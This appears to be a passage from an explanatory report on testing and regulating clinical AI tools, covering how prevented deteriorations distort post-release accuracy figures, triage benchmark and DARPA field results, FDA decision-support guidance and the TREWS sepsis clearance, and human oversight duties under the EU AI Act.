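After the software is released, a hospital needs to check whether it is still accurate as patients, staff and record systems change. Comparing its warnings with what later happened can be misleading, because a correct warning looks like a false alarm if staff act on it and prevent the predicted event.

Suppose an early warning system flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate if nobody responded. Another 10 patients deteriorate without being flagged. The table shows what the hospital would record if staff ignored every alert, and what it would record if they responded and prevented half of those 40 deteriorations.

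| | Staff ignore the alerts | Staff prevent half |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 10 | 10 |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

The model is equally good in both columns, but it looks worse in the hospital where staff use its alerts to save people. If staff prevented every deterioration, all 100 alerts would look false. Retraining the model on these records would make matters worse, because the new model would underestimate the danger of the warning signs and give lower risk scores to the next patients who had them.

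Sepsis alerts can also distort the figures the other way if they prompt the orders that researchers use to define sepsis, as may have happened in Houston. Because the two distortions act in opposite directions, a hospital can't correct for them by assuming that the true figure is higher or lower.

The most reliable way to measure the alerts' accuracy is to keep hiding them for a small, randomly chosen share of patients, but that becomes hard to justify once doctors believe the alerts save lives. A hospital can more easily track things that don't depend much on how staff respond to alerts, such as how often vital signs are missing or whether the number of alerts suddenly doubles. These checks can reveal a fault quickly, but they don't measure accuracy.

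### SAFE-Triage and the limits of a single score

Some researchers are trying to measure more than accuracy before a tool reaches patients. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) developed SAFE-Triage, a set of tests for triage software that talks to patients directly. Clinicians score the tool's clinical performance, its conversation with the patient and the summary it produces for staff, while laypeople score only the conversation. The tests also use automated measures of readability and consistency, and another language model as a judge. The full set includes simulations of rare diseases and conditions that a doctor must not miss.

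The test covered two tools. One was a language model with written instructions, and the other added fixed rules. Both worked through 40 written cases and assigned acuity levels to 10,030 patients from hospital records.

| | Instructions only | With added rules |
|---|---|---|
| Same level as the record | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Undertriage | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| Overtriage | 29.5% | 27.4% |
| Level 1 patients rated less urgent | 67.1% | 85.1% |
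| Undertriage of acute neurological complaints | 26.3% | 58.3% |
| Consistency of the level over 20 repeated runs | 85% | 100% |
| Average score from critical care clinicians, out of 6 | 5.75 | 4.63 |

The tool with added rules gave perfectly consistent triage levels, wrote shorter answers and scored better on a standard readability formula, but it was wrong more often and clinicians found it less clear. A hospital that tested only consistency and readability would have chosen the worse tool.

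The better tool also did much worse with level 1 patients, who need immediate lifesaving treatment, than its overall undertriage rate suggests. It underrated two-thirds of the patients whose records put them at that level. Nearly all of these errors were by one level, so a nurse would still see most of these patients as urgent. The tool with added rules put 45% of level 1 patients at level 3 or lower, where they might have to wait.

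Laypeople's scores hardly correlated with clinicians' scores for the same conversations, and laypeople trusted both tools less than clinicians did. A doctor's opinion is therefore a poor substitute for asking patients. The language model used as a judge ranked the clinicians' preferred tool higher, but its scores for individual cases correlated only weakly with theirs (about 0.19 on average). Its scores may be good enough for a rough comparison of two tools, but not for finding the conversations that went wrong.

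SAFE-Triage still relied on written cases and old records, so no patients described their own symptoms to the software. Heerschap and colleagues compared the tools' ratings with recorded acuity levels, which are often wrong.

### Robots at a staged disaster

The Triage Challenge run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, tests software under much rougher conditions. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round of field exercises from the viewpoint of Team Chiron, which came fourth of 11. Robots had up to 30 minutes to cross difficult ground, find simulated casualties (volunteers and mannequins) and report the casualties' injuries without touching them or receiving human help.

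Each casualty was worth up to 12 points. A correct report on severe bleeding or breathing difficulty earned four points in the first half of the exercise and two in the second half, because a late report is less useful to someone who is bleeding to death. Wounds and alertness together were worth another four points.

Chiron's robots used a separate program for each sign, and these programs often failed to produce an answer. The team added a Bayesian network, a model that estimates unobserved signs from observed ones. For example, if a camera detects an amputated leg, the network raises the probability of severe bleeding even if no program has detected blood. Three emergency medicine specialists defined the relationships between signs because there were no suitable records to learn them from.

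With the network, the system got 96 of a possible 180 findings right (53%), up from 25 (14%) without it. Most of the gain came from answering more often. The system attempted 95% of findings with the network and 31% without it, while its accuracy on those it attempted rose only from 46% to 56%. On severe bleeding, it was right for 12 of the 19 casualties it assessed, which is not much better than chance.

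The scoring encourages such guesses, because a wrong answer scores no worse than a missing one. At a real disaster, a false report that a casualty isn't bleeding could send medics elsewhere. Even so, the exercise revealed failures that no test on records could. For example, a hardware fault before the third mission, which simulated a plane crash, left the team without consistent data.

### Testing the nurse and the software together

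The DARPA robots worked alone, and SAFE-Triage scored the software's output. Neither test shows how clinicians respond to a wrong answer, although hospitals depend on them to catch it. Researchers seldom test clinicians and software together, whether by planting errors, as in Morey's experiment, or by reviewing real mistakes.

Planting errors in simulated cases is far more practical than waiting for real ones. If 50 nurses each work through cases that include four wrong suggestions, researchers can observe 200 responses to errors. If the nurses correct 80% of them, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, or somewhat more because one nurse's responses tend to resemble each other. If the software is wrong about 5% of real patients, experts would have to review about 4,000 patients' cases to find 200 errors. Adding a waiting room and a ringing telephone would bring the simulation closer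 to the conditions in which nurses have to catch mistakes.

SHAKED's developer, the neurologist Shahar Shelly, has proposed a design that such a test could evaluate. He wants the software to leave deliberate gaps in its reasoning for the doctor to fill in. *Humans Make More Mistakes* (Shahaf, 2026), a Hebrew article that the news site ynet published in partnership with the hospital, describes a conference where Shelly compared long-term use of decision aids to relying on a navigation app and said that people's own ability clearly declines. The gaps might keep doctors thinking, but they would also add back some of the work the software saved, and a tired doctor could fill them with whatever answer the software seemed to be leading to.

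### What American law exempts

In the United States, the main legal question is whether a decision aid counts as a medical device, which brings it under the FDA's supervision. In 2016 Congress exempted software that meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives her recommendations.
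4. It lets her review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

Although the conditions don't mention urgency, the FDA held in 2022 guidance that software for time-critical decisions fails the third condition, because it directs the clinician's judgement instead of supporting it. The agency based this on automation bias, which it said increases when people have too little time to consider other information. It added that clinicians may accept a single answer more readily than a list of options, and it treated a risk score for a specific disease as a single answer. It also held that software for time-critical decisions fails the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning.

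Brad Thompson, a regulatory lawyer, objected that the time-critical test had no basis in the statute and would handcuff developers and physicians, according to BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*. His objection is fairly strong for the third condition, since an urgent recommendation can still be only a recommendation. It is weaker for the fourth, because nobody can independently review a recommendation without enough time.

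The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued another version on 29 January. It moved the discussion of urgency and automation bias from the third condition to the fourth, where it fits the statute better.

| | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Time-critical decisions | Fail the third and fourth conditions | Fail the fourth condition |
| A single recommendation | Fails the third condition | The FDA won't enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
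| Risk score for a specific disease | Fails the third condition | The FDA may leave long-term heart risk alone, but not risk over the next 24 hours |
| When automation bias is more likely | With a single answer, and under time pressure | Under time pressure |

The FDA's wording is not entirely consistent. National Law Review reported that the agency had left a reference to time-critical decisions under the third condition, perhaps by oversight. The 29 January version still lists many examples of urgent software as failing "Criterion 3 or 4".

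Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, presented the agency's revised guidance as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulation, and it is right about emergency care. The FDA still classes as devices alarms for sepsis or stroke, alerts based on hourly pulse and oxygen readings, and software that advises whether to transfer a stroke patient. By the same reasoning, software that suggests an acuity level at a busy triage desk would normally be a device too.

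Software that suggests diagnoses is harder to classify. The revised guidance lets a program offer a list of diagnoses based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results without being regulated as a device, or a single diagnosis if the alternatives are very unlikely. A product like SHAKED might therefore go unregulated when a doctor uses it to think through a puzzling case, but count as a device when she uses it to decide who needs a scan immediately. Much depends on what the company says the product is for.

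The FDA also dropped its warning that automation bias is more likely when software gives a single answer. That warning was relevant to triage software, which typically suggests one triage level.

### The clearance of TREWS

The FDA cleared TREWS, under the name Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device, on 30 April 2026, almost 14 months after receiving the application. The agency used the 510(k) procedure, in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The procedure doesn't require evidence that the product saves lives.

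The comparison product was Sepsis ImmunoScore, which uses up to 22 pieces of information to calculate a single score for a patient whose doctor already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture. TREWS uses 115 and monitors every adult in the emergency department or on a ward, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. Bayesian Health, which prepared the summary that the FDA published, argues in it that these differences raise no new questions about safety or effectiveness. That is debatable, because a product that monitors every adult can interrupt clinicians about many patients who do not have sepsis.

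The main study covered 7,732 visits and stays at four American hospitals. A computer first ruled out patients with no sign of infection and related organ dysfunction. Physicians then reviewed the rest and decided who had sepsis and when it began. They also checked some of the patients the computer had ruled out.

| | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis whom TREWS flagged within 24 hours of onset | 79.4% (185 of 233) | 74.2% to 84.6% |
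| Patients without sepsis whom it never flagged | 89.5% (6,715 of 7,499) | 88.8% to 90.2% |
| Individual flags that were correct | 11.7% (221 of 1,895) | 10.0% to 13.2% |

The company's target was for the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed 80% on both of the first two measures. TREWS met this target for patients without sepsis but missed it for patients with sepsis. The FDA cleared the product on its overall performance, taking into account that only about 3% of these patients had sepsis, a smaller share than among patients for whom doctors use ImmunoScore. The rarity of sepsis explains a low share of correct flags but not the missed target, because rarity alone doesn't reduce the share of septic patients a system detects.

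Clinicians would have to rule out about 7.6 false flags for each correct one. Some patients had several flags, so the ratio is lower when counted by patient. The system flagged 784 people without sepsis and 185 people with sepsis in time, or about four to one.

The study also can't show that TREWS gives early warning, because a flag counted as correct if it came up to 24 hours before or after onset. A flag 20 hours after a patient became septic therefore counted the same as one 20 hours before. According to Healthcare Dive, the company says TREWS can detect sepsis nearly two to 48 hours faster than traditional methods, but in the FDA study, a flag 48 hours before onset would have counted as a false alarm.

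Bayesian Health calls TREWS the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to receive this clearance. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports that it flags sepsis up to 48 hours before a clinician suspects it. But TREWS's inputs include orders for procedures, drugs and specialist consultations, which doctors may place because they are already worried. The published study didn't compare the timing of flags with clinicians' first sign of suspicion, so label leakage could account for some of TREWS's accuracy. News of the clearance also repeated the 18% lower death rate from the 2022 study. That study compared prompt with slower responses to alerts and was not part of the main evidence in the summary.

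The clearance covers prescription use in adults, from their arrival in the emergency department or admission until they leave acute care. The company has not validated TREWS in children, maternity patients, people who had surgery in the previous 90 minutes or trauma patients whom staff have not yet stabilised. Clinicians must not diagnose sepsis from its flag alone.

The FDA regulates urgent software because clinicians may have too little time to review its advice, yet that last condition relies partly on their judgement to make the software safe. The company tested whether users understood the display and could carry out critical tasks, but the summary reports no measurement of how often they rejected false flags or recognised patients whom TREWS had missed. The summary also describes a plan to monitor accuracy after release and investigate any decline. If hospitals respond well to the flags,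 the company will have to work out whether an apparent decline is due to worse software or better patient care.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists emergency healthcare patient triage systems as high-risk, along with systems that classify emergency calls or decide which ambulance goes first. According to its preamble, these systems make decisions in "very critical situations for the life and health of persons". The classification depends on the software's purpose, so the same duties apply to a simple triage model and a large language model if both sort emergency patients.

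Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The Act also names automation bias and requires that this person be able to "remain aware" of it. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A nurse who can see that a risk score is wrong but cannot change or disregard it would not meet that standard.

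The requirement to keep clinicians aware of automation bias is reasonable but probably too weak on its own. In Qazi's first trial, planted errors misled the physicians even though they had been trained in AI. A developer could offer better evidence of effective oversight by measuring how many planted errors nurses catch when using the actual display at a realistic pace, although the Act sets no minimum.

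These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including emergency triage. An early warning system for ward patients may not count as emergency triage, but it can still be high-risk as a medical device that needs outside certification, in which case the duties apply from 2 August 2028. Software already on the market when the rules take effect generally falls under them only if its maker later changes the design significantly, so some hospitals may keep using older triage tools that never had to meet the new standard.
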